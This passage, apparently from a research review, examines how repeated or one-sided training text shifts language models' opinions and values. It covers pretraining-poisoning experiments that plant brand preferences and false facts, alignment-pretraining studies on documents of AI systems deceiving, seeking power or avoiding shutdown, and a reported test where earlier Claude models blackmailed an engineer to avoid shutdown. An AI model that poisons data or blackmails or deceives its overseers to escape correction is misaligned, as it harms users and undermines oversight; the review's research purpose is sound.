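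How a text presents its claim could also matter. Slocum and colleagues used documents that treated the false baking temperature as accepted fact. A column has a named author, so a model could learn from 200 copies only that this columnist opposes curfews. None of the experiments on facts tests whether this happens.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to opinion. It describes training models on first-person reactions that reflect a belief about oneself, such as being worthless or lovable. No one can look up whether such a belief is correct, yet the models' choices of belief shifted by 14 to 23 points on average, depending on the model. The shifts hardly changed when the analysis excluded test items that closely resembled the training examples. This suggests that training text can instil evaluative beliefs as well as facts.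 But the models learned from many different reactions, so the experiment doesn't show whether repeating a single reaction would have the same effect.

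## Training experiments on stances and values: adding more of one viewpoint

Several research groups have directly tested whether training text changes a model's answers to questions that have no agreed answer, which experiments on facts can't show. They added text that favoured one political side, one brand or one way of behaving, then measured what the model's outputs favoured. Nearly all of them varied the total amount of text supporting a viewpoint, not the number of copies of a single text.

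### Partisan text and brand preferences

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further trained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to score respondents from −10 to 10 on a social and an economic scale. Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text moved it by 0.64.

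The political compass test is a rough measure, and critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. But the partisan text also affected a task that didn't involve giving opinions. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning news did slightly better than the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts at detecting hate speech against Black people (89.9 against 88.0), and slightly worse at detecting it against white people (86.2 against 86.9). These differences are too small to show that the models' values changed, but they suggest that the training affected more than their answers to political statements.

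They also tried to produce an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text and for more passes. Neither method pushed its scores towards the ends of the scales. The extra passes are the part of this experiment most like duplication, but they repeated every document equally, as did the extra half-pass in the Pythia models.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, added one-sided text during pretraining. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from invented conversations. In each conversation, a user asked the assistant to compare two things, and the assistant always favoured the same one of each pair, such as HP printers over Epson printers, or Mont Blanc over Everest as the taller mountain. There were 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, each with 40 questions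 for training and 10 for testing. On the test questions, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the chosen option. Even after post-training, the models favoured the chosen products and the false facts more often than models trained without the added text.

The experiment had only about 4,000 distinct conversations (40 questions for each of 100 comparisons), most of them a few sentences long. Each must have been repeated hundreds of times to fill 100 million tokens, but Zhang and colleagues did not vary repetition separately from the amount of text.

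### How much text it takes to shift a preference

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how the effect depends on the amount of added text and the size of the model. They used three of the same brand comparisons: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured the first brand for reasons such as safety or cost. They used 40 for training and 20 for testing.

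They then trained models of five sizes from scratch, with the added text making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They scored each model by the percentage of test texts it gave a higher probability than the same text with the brand names swapped. Base models without the added text scored 52% to 55%. The table shows the increase in score from the added text, in percentage points.

| Parameters | 0.001% of tokens | 0.01% of tokens | 0.1% of tokens | 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
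|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

In the largest base model, one token in 100,000 moved the score by 11 points, and a hundred times as much text had less than twice the effect.

At the smallest share, larger models shifted more. One likely reason is that they trained on more copies. Graf and colleagues gave each model about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so the same share of the corpus contained more text for a larger model. Forty texts of about 50 tokens each come to 2,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on 2.6 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was 26,000 tokens, or about 13 copies of each text. For the largest model, the same share was about 260 copies. Sorting the 15 base-model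 results by the estimated number of copies gives a regular pattern:

| Copies of each text | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 13 to 52 | 3 to 7 |
| 130 to 260 | 10 to 11 |
| 300 to 520 | 15 to 16 |
| 1,300 to 26,000 | 18 to 21 |

The number of copies predicts the shift better than the share does. The 65-million-parameter model at 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% were both trained on about 130 to 140 copies of each text, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points, although the second share was ten times smaller. In the *Hubble* experiments, by contrast, the same number of copies had a weaker effect in a larger corpus, but the models compared were the same size. Here the larger corpora were always paired with larger models, which probably learn more from each copy, and this could offset the effect of the larger corpus.

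The curfew column's 200 reprints would make up about 0.000001% of a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a thousandth of the smallest share that Graf and colleagues tested. The column is much closer to the tested range by number of texts, because the smallest amount they used was about 520 short texts in total for each brand pair. That amount moved the smallest model by 3 points.

The larger models' preference for the promoted brand levelled off at a little over 70% of comparisons. At a share of 0.1%, the largest model trained on about a million texts that favoured Boeing over Airbus, almost certainly more than all the ordinary text in its corpus that compared the two. A model that matched these frequencies and applied them to new questions would have favoured Boeing nearly every time. Allen-Zhu and Li found, using invented biographies, that many copies of a few texts taught a model their wording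 better than their content, which may also explain the shortfall here.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

A preference for Boeing is a narrow stance. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing values in *Alignment Pretraining*. They asked whether a model's behavior as an AI assistant depends on how its pretraining corpus describes AI systems. They measured misalignment, here meaning a tendency to choose actions that developers don't want, such as deceiving people, gaining power or avoiding shutdown.

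The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on articles, podcast transcripts and textbook chapters about AI safety. In each scenario, an AI system can choose between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would serve its own ends. In one scenario, the system is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly pass on its own goals.

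For the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and transcripts, several language models then wrote documents in which an AI system faced a similar choice, took one of the two actions and rejected the other for stated reasons. The documents included research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. On average, each scenario had about 2,800 documents with the good choice and about as many with the bad one, nearly 15 million in all. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the 1,503 textbook scenarios, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

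They call this method upsampling, but they added new documents instead of repeating existing ones. There were about 5.5 billion tokens of each kind of document, and a model trained on about that many, so it saw each document about once. But thousands of these documents described the same decision in similar circumstances, using different words. In the terms used for the curfew column, they were closer to semantic duplicates than to exact ones.

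Tice and colleagues trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% added documents, which were all good for one model and all bad for the other. To score a model, they told it that it was an AI, gave it a scenario with the two actions labelled A and B, and recorded which letter it chose. They averaged the results over eight versions of the prompt, including both orders of the actions, because small models often favour whichever option comes first.

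| Training text | Misaligned choices, base model | Same, textbook scenarios | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| With added documents about bad behaviour | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| With added documents about good behaviour | 9% | 6% | 13% |

*(The first and last columns of figures are for the scenarios based on articles and transcripts.)*

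Documents about good behaviour had a large effect, even in scenarios that had no matching documents. The same amount of text about bad behaviour raised misaligned choices by only six points and had no effect on the textbook scenarios. A viewpoint's share of the training data alone therefore doesn't determine the size of its effect.

Timing explains part of this asymmetry. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the added documents only in the last billion training tokens. In these versions, half a billion tokens about bad behaviour, less than a tenth of the original amount, raised misaligned choices to 73%, while the same amount about good behaviour cut them to 1%. Adding text late in training also increased memorization in the *Hubble* experiments, so timing might matter for opinions too.

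Whether the added documents changed the models' values is less clear. The textbook scenarios were new, but they covered the same kinds of danger in the same two-choice format. The base models barely differed on a questionnaire about five broad personality traits. Models trained on stories with kind and loyal AI characters also improved much less on the scenarios than models trained on the targeted documents. The experiment therefore shows a disposition across many situations of one type, which is more than a stance on a single question, but it doesn't establish a general change of character. Each condition had only one training run because of the cost.

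### What post-training removes

All the models in the last two experiments were trained further, with very different results. Graf and colleagues tuned their models on ordinary conversations that contained none of the added text. At the 0.1% share, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but the two largest kept less than 15%. At the lowest share, the largest model kept about a fifth. By then the differences were only one to three points, which could easily be noise with 20 test texts per brand pair.

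In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, most of the effect of the good documents survived post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 36 points less often than the ordinary model. Afterwards the gap was 22 to 29 points, depending on the prompt's instructions. The small effect of the bad documents reversed, and the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it more clearly. However, when the bad documents came at the end of pretraining, the model still chose misaligned actions more often than the ordinary one after post-training (46% against 35%).

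The amount and variety of the added text probably help explain why so much more survived in Tice and colleagues' experiment than in Graf and colleagues', since 40 short texts about two carmakers give a model much less to generalise from than millions of documents that describe choices and the reasons for them. Model size can't explain the difference, because Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less, yet Tice and colleagues' models kept more despite being five times larger than the largest that Graf and colleagues tested.

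The content of post-training may matter too. Both groups took their example conversations from the same collection, but Graf and colleagues used only the parts about safety and general chat, while Tice and colleagues used all of it, including a lot of mathematics, programming and logic. The collection's safety examples overlapped little with the scenarios because they were mostly about refusing to help people do harm, not about deception or power-seeking by AI systems.

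More direct evidence for this explanation comes from two experiments on compassion for animals, a value that post-training rarely addresses. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes in many fields. The model scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, against 40% for a model trained on question-and-answer examples. The comparison was uneven, because the first model saw 27 times as many relevant tokens. The effect extended to compassion for humans, which the documents didn't discuss, so this is one of the better candidates for a change of value. But the advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction tuning.

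Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, then gave a similar compassion-trained model 5,000 examples of either general assistance or programming.

| Later training | Score for compassion towards animals |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| General assistance | 35.7% |
| Programming | 65.2% |

The programming examples did not significantly change the model's compassion, while the general assistance examples removed much of it. This fits the idea that post-training mostly changes behaviour close to its subject matter. However, the general examples also lowered the model's score on a broader test of moral reasoning, from 58% to 46%, so some of the loss may have been part of a general decline. Seawell and colleagues used only 30 English questions for the main comparison. They also didn't include a model trained without the compassion documents, which would have shown how much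 of the documents' original effect remained.

When a developer adds text can also affect how well its influence lasts. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data sources but started adding safety-related text at different points. Models often stayed safest through later, harmless fine-tuning if the additions began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining instead of at the start.

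### Removed, or only hidden?

Part of the apparent loss of preferences after tuning in the experiment by Graf and colleagues may come from a change in how the models were tested. They tested each base model in the same format as the added text but tested the tuned models as chat assistants. A preference could remain linked to the original format and have little effect in a chat. Consistent with this, plain text without chat labels, the kind most like a newspaper column, raised the largest base model's score by 18.2 points, but after tuning the effect was −0.3.

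Traces of individual documents seem to last longer than preferences. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) studies OLMo 2, the predecessor of *Olmo 3*, by comparing a model that trained once on certain documents with one that didn't. After both models went through identical post-training, about 90% of the average difference between them remained, although it had become harder to detect in any single document. Post-training can therefore leave a measurable trace of a text even if it changes what the assistant says about the text's subject.

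*The Neutral Mask* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that post-training hides a model's partisan structure but leaves it intact. The experiment pushed the internal activity of a base model and its post-trained version in partisan directions. On politically charged prompts, the base model's writing became partisan, while the post-trained model's stayed balanced. A numerical partisan score moved by exactly the same amount in both models, but this is weak evidence that the structure survived. The score depends only on the direction of the push, so it would have moved equally whatever the models wrote. The difference in the writing is more informative, because it shows that post-training can stop partisan internal activity from producing partisan text.

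Post-training can also add a political lean. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of three model families and attributes most of their partisan pattern to post-training. But *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that OLMo 3's base model already leaned the same way as its later versions, and that post-training strengthened the lean on several issues. The models and tests differ, so both findings could be correct.

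### What later training can change

Developers have more control over post-training than over the web, so they might try to correct an unwanted opinion during post-training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to do this with misaligned behaviour. Some earlier Claude models would resort to blackmail in a fictional test in which an AI agent learns that an engineer is having an affair and is about to shut it down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the company's safety training had covered mostly chat, with few examples of an AI acting on its own. In situations that the training didn't cover, the model relied on expectations from pretraining, probably including some from science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI character had a name other than Claude.

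They first trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant resisted temptations similar to those in the tests. This reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Conversations in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%, so explaining the reasons for the desired behaviour was more effective than only repeating it. A third set, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens as the test-like conversations did with about 85 million. It also produced better results on a broader audit.

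Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents that resembled pretraining text. Some discussed Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Others were stories about admirable AI characters. Training on both kinds reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, a later training stage that rewards good responses. Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because their models were smaller or because their stories focused more on plot. Anthropic's stories described the characters' decisions and motives in detail.

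These results suggest that later training can replace expectations from pretraining, but its effects may be limited to the situations it covers. For example, a developer might train an assistant to give balanced answers to direct questions about curfews. If the training didn't also cover drafting a council speech or summarising a debate about teenagers, the repeated column could still influence how the assistant does those tasks. None of these experiments tested such a case.

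### Many copies or many authors

These experiments all increased the share of training text that supported a viewpoint, but the added text came from very different sources. Feng and colleagues used posts and articles by many real authors. Zhang, Graf and their colleagues heavily repeated small sets of short texts. Tice and colleagues used millions of distinct documents written by a handful of language models. All of these methods changed what models favoured, so the effect doesn't require exact copying. The experiments with small sets suggest that repeating a small set of texts can be enough to shift a preference, at least when the set contains 40 texts. But none of the groups kept the amount of text fixed while varying the number of distinct texts.

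The experiments on facts suggest that varied wording would have more effect than exact copies in such a test, but the gradient measurements by Kazdan and colleagues suggest that the difference might be small in a capable model. Researchers have also trained models further on scripted Chinese state news, a more natural kind of repeated text, but without the same comparison they can't separate the effect of repetition from that of the amount of one-sided text.

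The experiments also don't show overweighting, because the papers report the added text as a share of all training tokens, while frequency matching depends on its share of the text about the question. A few thousand documents could be a tiny part of a corpus but most of its text about a local curfew. The same number would hardly change the balance on a subject as common as abortion or taxation.

A direct test would start with 800 columns by different authors, half supporting free buses and half opposing them. One model would train on all 800. A second would train on the 400 opposing columns and 400 copies of a single supporting column, with the same total length. A third would train on the 400 opposing columns and one copy of that supporting column. If the second model favoured free buses as much as the first, copies would have shifted its stance as much as columns by different authors. If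 it answered like the third, the extra copies would have had no effect on its stance, even if it could recite the column. Questions about road pricing or public libraries could show whether any change extended to other topics.

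## Comparing corpora with models: do models lean the way their training text leans?

The experiments so far changed the training text and measured what happened. Other researchers start with existing models whose corpora are public. They estimate which side the documents take on a set of issues, ask the model about the same issues, and correlate the two. This method uses real web text in its real proportions, including copies. But a correlation doesn't show that the corpus caused the model's lean. The evidence for causation comes from experiments like those with partisan news and Reddit posts.

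### Eight policy issues

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, by Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues, compares the political leanings of several open models with those of their training data. The latest of its several versions covers OLMo 3, Falcon and Pythia.

They drew random samples from each corpus, giving every document the same chance of selection. Language models then labelled the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and labelled their positions on eight broad issues, such as migration and the welfare state. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the corpus has a stance of

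(S − O) / (S + O),

which ranges from −1 to 1. To score the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. One is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, across different wordings and prompts, and the same formula turned its agreements and disagreements into a stance.

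Few documents were political. In a sample of about 300,000 from Dolma, the main pretraining corpus of OLMo 2, 4.2% leaned left and 1.5% leaned right. Across the corpora in the latest version, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 to 1 and 6.3 to 1.

The models mostly leaned the same way as their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88 (0.90 in the study's first version). Base models already had this lean, although they answered less consistently than assistants. The weakest correlation, 0.66 between Pythia and The Pile, is not statistically significant with only eight issues.

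### Different corpora, similar politics

The stances in the corpora were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, even though different teams had built the corpora with different filters and deduplication rules. The table, based on counts published by Ceron and colleagues, shows how many of the documents that took a side took the left-leaning one.

| Left-leaning position | Dolma (OLMo 2) | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2 fine-tuning data |
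|---|---|---|---|---|
| For a larger welfare state | 77% | 68% | 68% | 92% |
| For an open foreign policy | 62% | 61% | 59% | 86% |
| For more environmental protection | 80% | 79% | 77% | 97% |
| For a liberal society | 79% | 76% | 75% | 97% |
| Against tougher law and order | 58% | 57% | 58% | 69% |
| Against free-market economic policy | 76% | 74% | 73% | 71% |
| Against restraint in public spending | 78% | 71% | 73% | 77% |
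| Against stricter migration policy | 59% | 54% | 54% | 84% |

RefinedWeb and The Pile are never more than about three percentage points apart, even though RefinedWeb's developers removed near-duplicates and repeated passages, while about two-thirds of the documents in The Pile are exact duplicates. If copies had a very different political mix from other documents, the two corpora should differ more, unless some other difference between them cancelled the effect. This is some of the best evidence that deduplication rules have little effect on a corpus's overall political balance.

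The comparison has two weaknesses. An earlier version of the study tested the Pythia model trained on the deduplicated Pile, and if the sample also came from the deduplicated Pile, the contrast is much smaller. Most duplicates in the Pile come from sources that were repeated whole, so they are weak evidence about syndicated columns.

In the latest version, OLMo 3's corpora differed significantly from both RefinedWeb and The Pile in how strongly they leaned to one side on free-market economics and foreign policy. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) reports, based on 15 topics, that C4 leaned clearly left on social topics such as gender equality and abortion rights but was fairly balanced on economic ones. In contrast, the three pretraining corpora in the table lean about as far left on economics as on social questions. C4 may be different, or the gap may come from the choice of topics and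 the labelling method, since the C4 study had language models label documents while playing people with different political views.

### Corpora or the public?

A model might lean the same way as its corpus only because both reflect public opinion. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, using 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 people about each case. For example, 54% of respondents (77% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats) agreed with the court that states could not ban large religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic.

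Xu and colleagues searched five corpora for documents that mentioned each case or its subject. They used Llama 3 70B to rate how strongly each document supported the court's decision, from 1 to 5. They then asked eight assistants for their own views, 30 times per case.

The answers of two versions of OLMo correlated with the stance of Dolma, the corpus they had trained on, at 0.57 and 0.63. They correlated significantly less with the survey respondents. Even at the higher correlation, Dolma's stance accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the model's answers from case to case.

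Results for the other models were less consistent. Llama 3 had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its training data, and 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, had no significant correlation with its corpora, perhaps because it also learned from text in other languages. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) argue more generally that political bias needs to be measured separately in each language.

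The GPT-4o result is the biggest problem for this method. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o's training data, but the model's answers also matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR significantly better than they matched the public. GPT-4o may have trained on similar web pages. But a model can match a corpus it may never have used, so a match doesn't identify the text that shaped its answers.

### Why a high correlation is easy to get

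With eight issues, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Even an observed correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value from about 0.46 to 0.98.

The wording of the questions also makes high correlations easier to get. Ceron and colleagues worded their issues so that support is the left-leaning position on four and the right-leaning position on the other four. A left-leaning corpus and a left-leaning model therefore both have positive stances on the first four and negative stances on the rest. A hypothetical model that leaned left by the same amount on every issue would have a correlation of 0.93 with OLMo 2's Dolma, which is higher than the average for the real models. The study is good evidence that the models and their corpora both lean left, but much weaker evidence that a model leans further on the issues where its corpus leans further,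 as one would expect if its leanings matched the text issue by issue.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strongly a model leans. Suppose 60% of documents support free buses, 50% support a new stadium and 40% support a curfew. If a model's answers favor these policies 100%, 50% and 0% of the time, its correlation with the corpus is 1, even though it exaggerates the differences fivefold. A model whose answers favored them 51%, 50% and 49% of the time would also score 1. These studies therefore can't show whether models match, amplify or flatten the frequencies in their training data, so they can't show overweighting.

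### Labels with a lean of their own

Language models labelled the documents in all of these studies, and their own political leanings may have affected the labels. The problem is most direct in the study by Xu and colleagues, where Llama 3 both rated the documents and answered the questions. Some of its correlation with RedPajama could come from the same leaning affecting both its ratings and its answers. A person independently rated 60 of the documents, and those ratings correlated with Llama 3's at 0.68. That is reasonable agreement, but Llama 3's ratings could still be consistently slanted.

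An earlier version of the study by Ceron and colleagues gives enough detail to check for such a slant. They tested their labelling model, a version of Llama 3.1, on 4,434 news articles that people had already labelled. It identified left-leaning and right-leaning articles equally well, at 66% each. But the published error rates imply that it wrongly labelled about 410 articles as left-leaning and about 160 as right-leaning. Since most web pages are neutral, mistakes of this kind could add noticeably to the left-leaning total.

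The latest version uses newer labelling models, which changed some results. Documents in OLMo 2's Dolma were evenly split on an open foreign policy under the old labels, but under the new ones 62% of those that took a side were in favour, even though the corpus was apparently the same. The lean on welfare, the environment and migration was also weaker with the newer models. The direction of the lean stayed the same on most issues, but its size is uncertain.

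Ceron and colleagues also checked the lean by counting documents from news outlets with a known political leaning, a method that doesn't rely on a model's reading of each document. Left-leaning outlets supplied 80% to 86% of these documents, but 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) leaned left. An earlier version of the paper corrected for this imbalance and put the left-leaning share at 59% to 65%. The corpora therefore probably lean left, but less than the raw counts suggest.

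### Post-training data with the same lean

Even if an assistant's views perfectly matched its pretraining corpus, it might have learned them from its fine-tuning data. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data leaned further left than Dolma on six of the eight issues (last column of the table). Of the 313 fine-tuning documents that took a side on environmental protection, only 9 opposed more protection.

Researchers have long suspected that post-training shifts models' opinions. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that training on human feedback had moved models towards the opinions of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. One possible reason, mentioned in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Political Bias in Language Models*, is that companies hire people to rate a model's answers, and those people's views may affect the ratings.

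OLMo 3's base model leaned the same way before any post-training, so post-training can't fully explain the lean. Xu and colleagues tested only assistants, so their results can't separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. They found no significant correlation between OLMo's answers and two sets of post-training data, but this is weak evidence because only 15 of the 32 cases had relevant documents in one set and only 10 in the other.

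### Copies or authors?

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Ceron and colleagues compared each side's share of documents with its share of distinct authors or texts. A random sample counts each copy as a separate document, so it reflects any duplication left in the corpus. This is fine for predicting what a model learns, because the training loss also counts every copy, but it doesn't show why one side has more documents. Three left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one could mean that three times as many people wrote left-leaning pieces, or that editors reprinted left-leaning pieces three times as often.

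The count of news outlets comes closest to separating these explanations. In the earlier version of the study by Ceron and colleagues, the corrected shares imply that an average left-leaning outlet supplied 1.5 to 1.9 times as many documents as an average right-leaning one. Left-leaning outlets may have published more articles, more of their articles may have passed the developers' quality filters, or crawlers may have collected the same articles more often. Only repeated collection is duplication, and an outlet count can't distinguish it from the other two causes. It also counts a syndicated column under each outlet that printed it, not under the columnist.

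The samples are too small to reveal the copies. A sample of 300,000 documents from a corpus of three billion contains one document in 10,000. A column with 400 copies has about a 4% chance of appearing in such a sample, and if one copy does appear, it looks like any other column.

A researcher could avoid this problem by searching the full corpus for copies of each political document in the sample, then weighting each document by one divided by its number of copies. In the earlier example of 1,000 documents about free buses, a typical sample of 100 would contain 60 in favour, of which 40 would be copies of the same column. The full corpus contains 400 copies of that column, so the 40 in the sample would together count as 0.1 of a document. The weighted total would be 20.1 in favour and 40 opposed, so 33% would be in favour, which is the true share of authors.

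The most informative issues would be those where the share of documents favouring a position differs from the share of distinct texts favouring it. If 60% of documents but only 33% of distinct texts favour free buses, a base model's answers might show which figure it follows. The two shares are most likely to differ on narrow or local questions, or where one organisation supplies much of the text, and the eight broad issues used so far would not reveal such cases.

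## Case study: state-scripted news, from web corpus to model answers

A random sample of web pages can't reveal how many of them copy the same text. Researchers can find copies more easily when they have the original, as they do for news articles that the Chinese government orders newspapers to print. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for the wording of such articles in a web corpus and for signs of its influence in models' answers. The paper's six studies are the most complete account of how a repeated viewpoint might reach a model, although none isolates the effect of repetition.

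### How one script reaches many newspapers

China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the media, regularly orders newspapers to carry articles written by the central government. Many come from Xinhua, the state news agency. Newspapers across the country print the same article on the same day, sometimes with small changes. Researchers call this scripted news.

Newspapers everywhere also reprint wire stories by choice, so shared text doesn't prove that the government gave an order. *Speaking with One Voice*, a research brief from Stanford's SCCEI, a centre that studies China's economy and institutions, explains how researchers distinguished ordered reprinting from voluntary reprinting. They looked for groups of similar articles that appeared on the same day in at least 10 of 46 newspapers. Weather and football reports rarely spread that widely. They also checked the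 pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives.

According to *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025), by Waight, Yuan and colleagues, the scripted share of front-page articles in party newspapers rose from 5% to about 20% in a decade. Individual newspapers also made fewer changes to the scripts, so scripted news became more uniform. SCCEI reports that scripts made up 41% of articles about diplomacy and 4% of those about everyday living conditions. A plain report on heavy rain in May 2012 was also scripted.

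A script spreads much as the syndicated curfew column did, but editors print the script because they are ordered to. Two hundred copies of it therefore show only how far the order reached, whereas two hundred editors choosing to print a column reveals something about what they and their readers value.

### State text in a deduplicated corpus

For their first study, Waight and colleagues collected about 423,000 scripted articles after removing duplicates. They added about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries officially approved news. They call both sets state-coordinated media. They then searched for the same wording in the 189 million Chinese pages of CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl.

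They compared documents by their runs of five words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, and each run counts once, the cosine similarity is

|A ∩ B| / √(|A| × |B|).

A page counted as a match if its similarity to any state-coordinated article was at least 0.2. About 3.1 million pages matched, or 1.64% of the total. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Pages about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

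CulturaX was already deduplicated, but many of these matches share far too little text for deduplication to catch. If two documents are equally long, a cosine similarity of 0.2 means that they share a fifth of their five-word runs, which gives a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.11. They would have to share 89% to reach the Jaccard similarity of 0.8 above which a typical rule deletes near-duplicates. The MinHash settings used for FineWeb would detect about one in three million pairs with a Jaccard similarity of 0.11.

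A complete reprint can also survive deduplication if the page contains enough other text. A page that reproduces an entire script but is 25 times as long has a cosine similarity to the script of 0.2, which counts as a match, but a Jaccard similarity of only 0.04. Such pages seem to be common. When research assistants compared matched pages with scripts, they most often found that the page had no single subject, typically because it combined several pieces of content.

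The threshold of 0.2 is low, but it identifies copying fairly well. Two assistants separately judged pairs with similarities between 0.2 and 0.3. One concluded that 86% of the pairs shared text because of copying, and the other concluded that 95% did. Both figures include pairs in which the two documents had copied from a third.

However, most matches were not reprints of whole articles. Waight and colleagues think the spread of standard official phrases across the Chinese internet probably explains more of the matches than direct collection of scripted articles does. The 3.1 million pages therefore contain a mixture of reprints, excerpts and stock phrases. Deleting whole duplicate pages would remove few copies of a slogan that recurs in thousands of otherwise different documents.

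Only 12% of the matched pages came from known government or news sites, compared with 8% of all Chinese pages in CulturaX. The true share is probably higher, because the list of sites was incomplete. But the ten sites with the most matches included the sites of a biotechnology company and a machine manufacturer. A developer who excluded official media from a corpus would therefore leave much of the scripted text in place. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the text spreads in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) as "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts, and ordinary webpages".

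The same article repeats the study's claim that state-coordinated text is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. This exaggerates the difference, because it compares pages on any site that share wording with state media to pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, they matched 0.13% of CulturaX. By that measure, state-coordinated text was about 12 times as common, still a large gap for two collections of similar size.

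### Phrases that commercial models had memorized

CulturaX is only a stand-in for the undisclosed training data of commercial models. To find out whether those models had also trained on state-coordinated media, Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorized. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and compared its continuation with the original. They counted a phrase as memorized if the edits needed to turn the model's ending into the original came to less than 40% of the longer ending's length.

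Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases. These rates were at least as high as for ordinary web phrases, even though the state phrases should have been harder to guess. In a sample of CulturaX, 44% of the openings of ordinary phrases had only one continuation, compared with 6% for state phrases. Many of the ordinary phrases were website disclaimers, such as a notice that an article represents only its author's views.

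In Waight and colleagues' sample of CulturaX, the opening of a typical state phrase occurred 89 times, while that of a typical ordinary phrase occurred 3,469 times. These counts don't support their suggestion that models memorized the state phrases because they were repeated more often. The suggestion could still hold for commercial models, whose developers may have filtered out more of the disclaimers or used corpora with more state media than CulturaX. The memorization is good evidence that the models trained on official wording, but weak evidence about how many copies they trained on.

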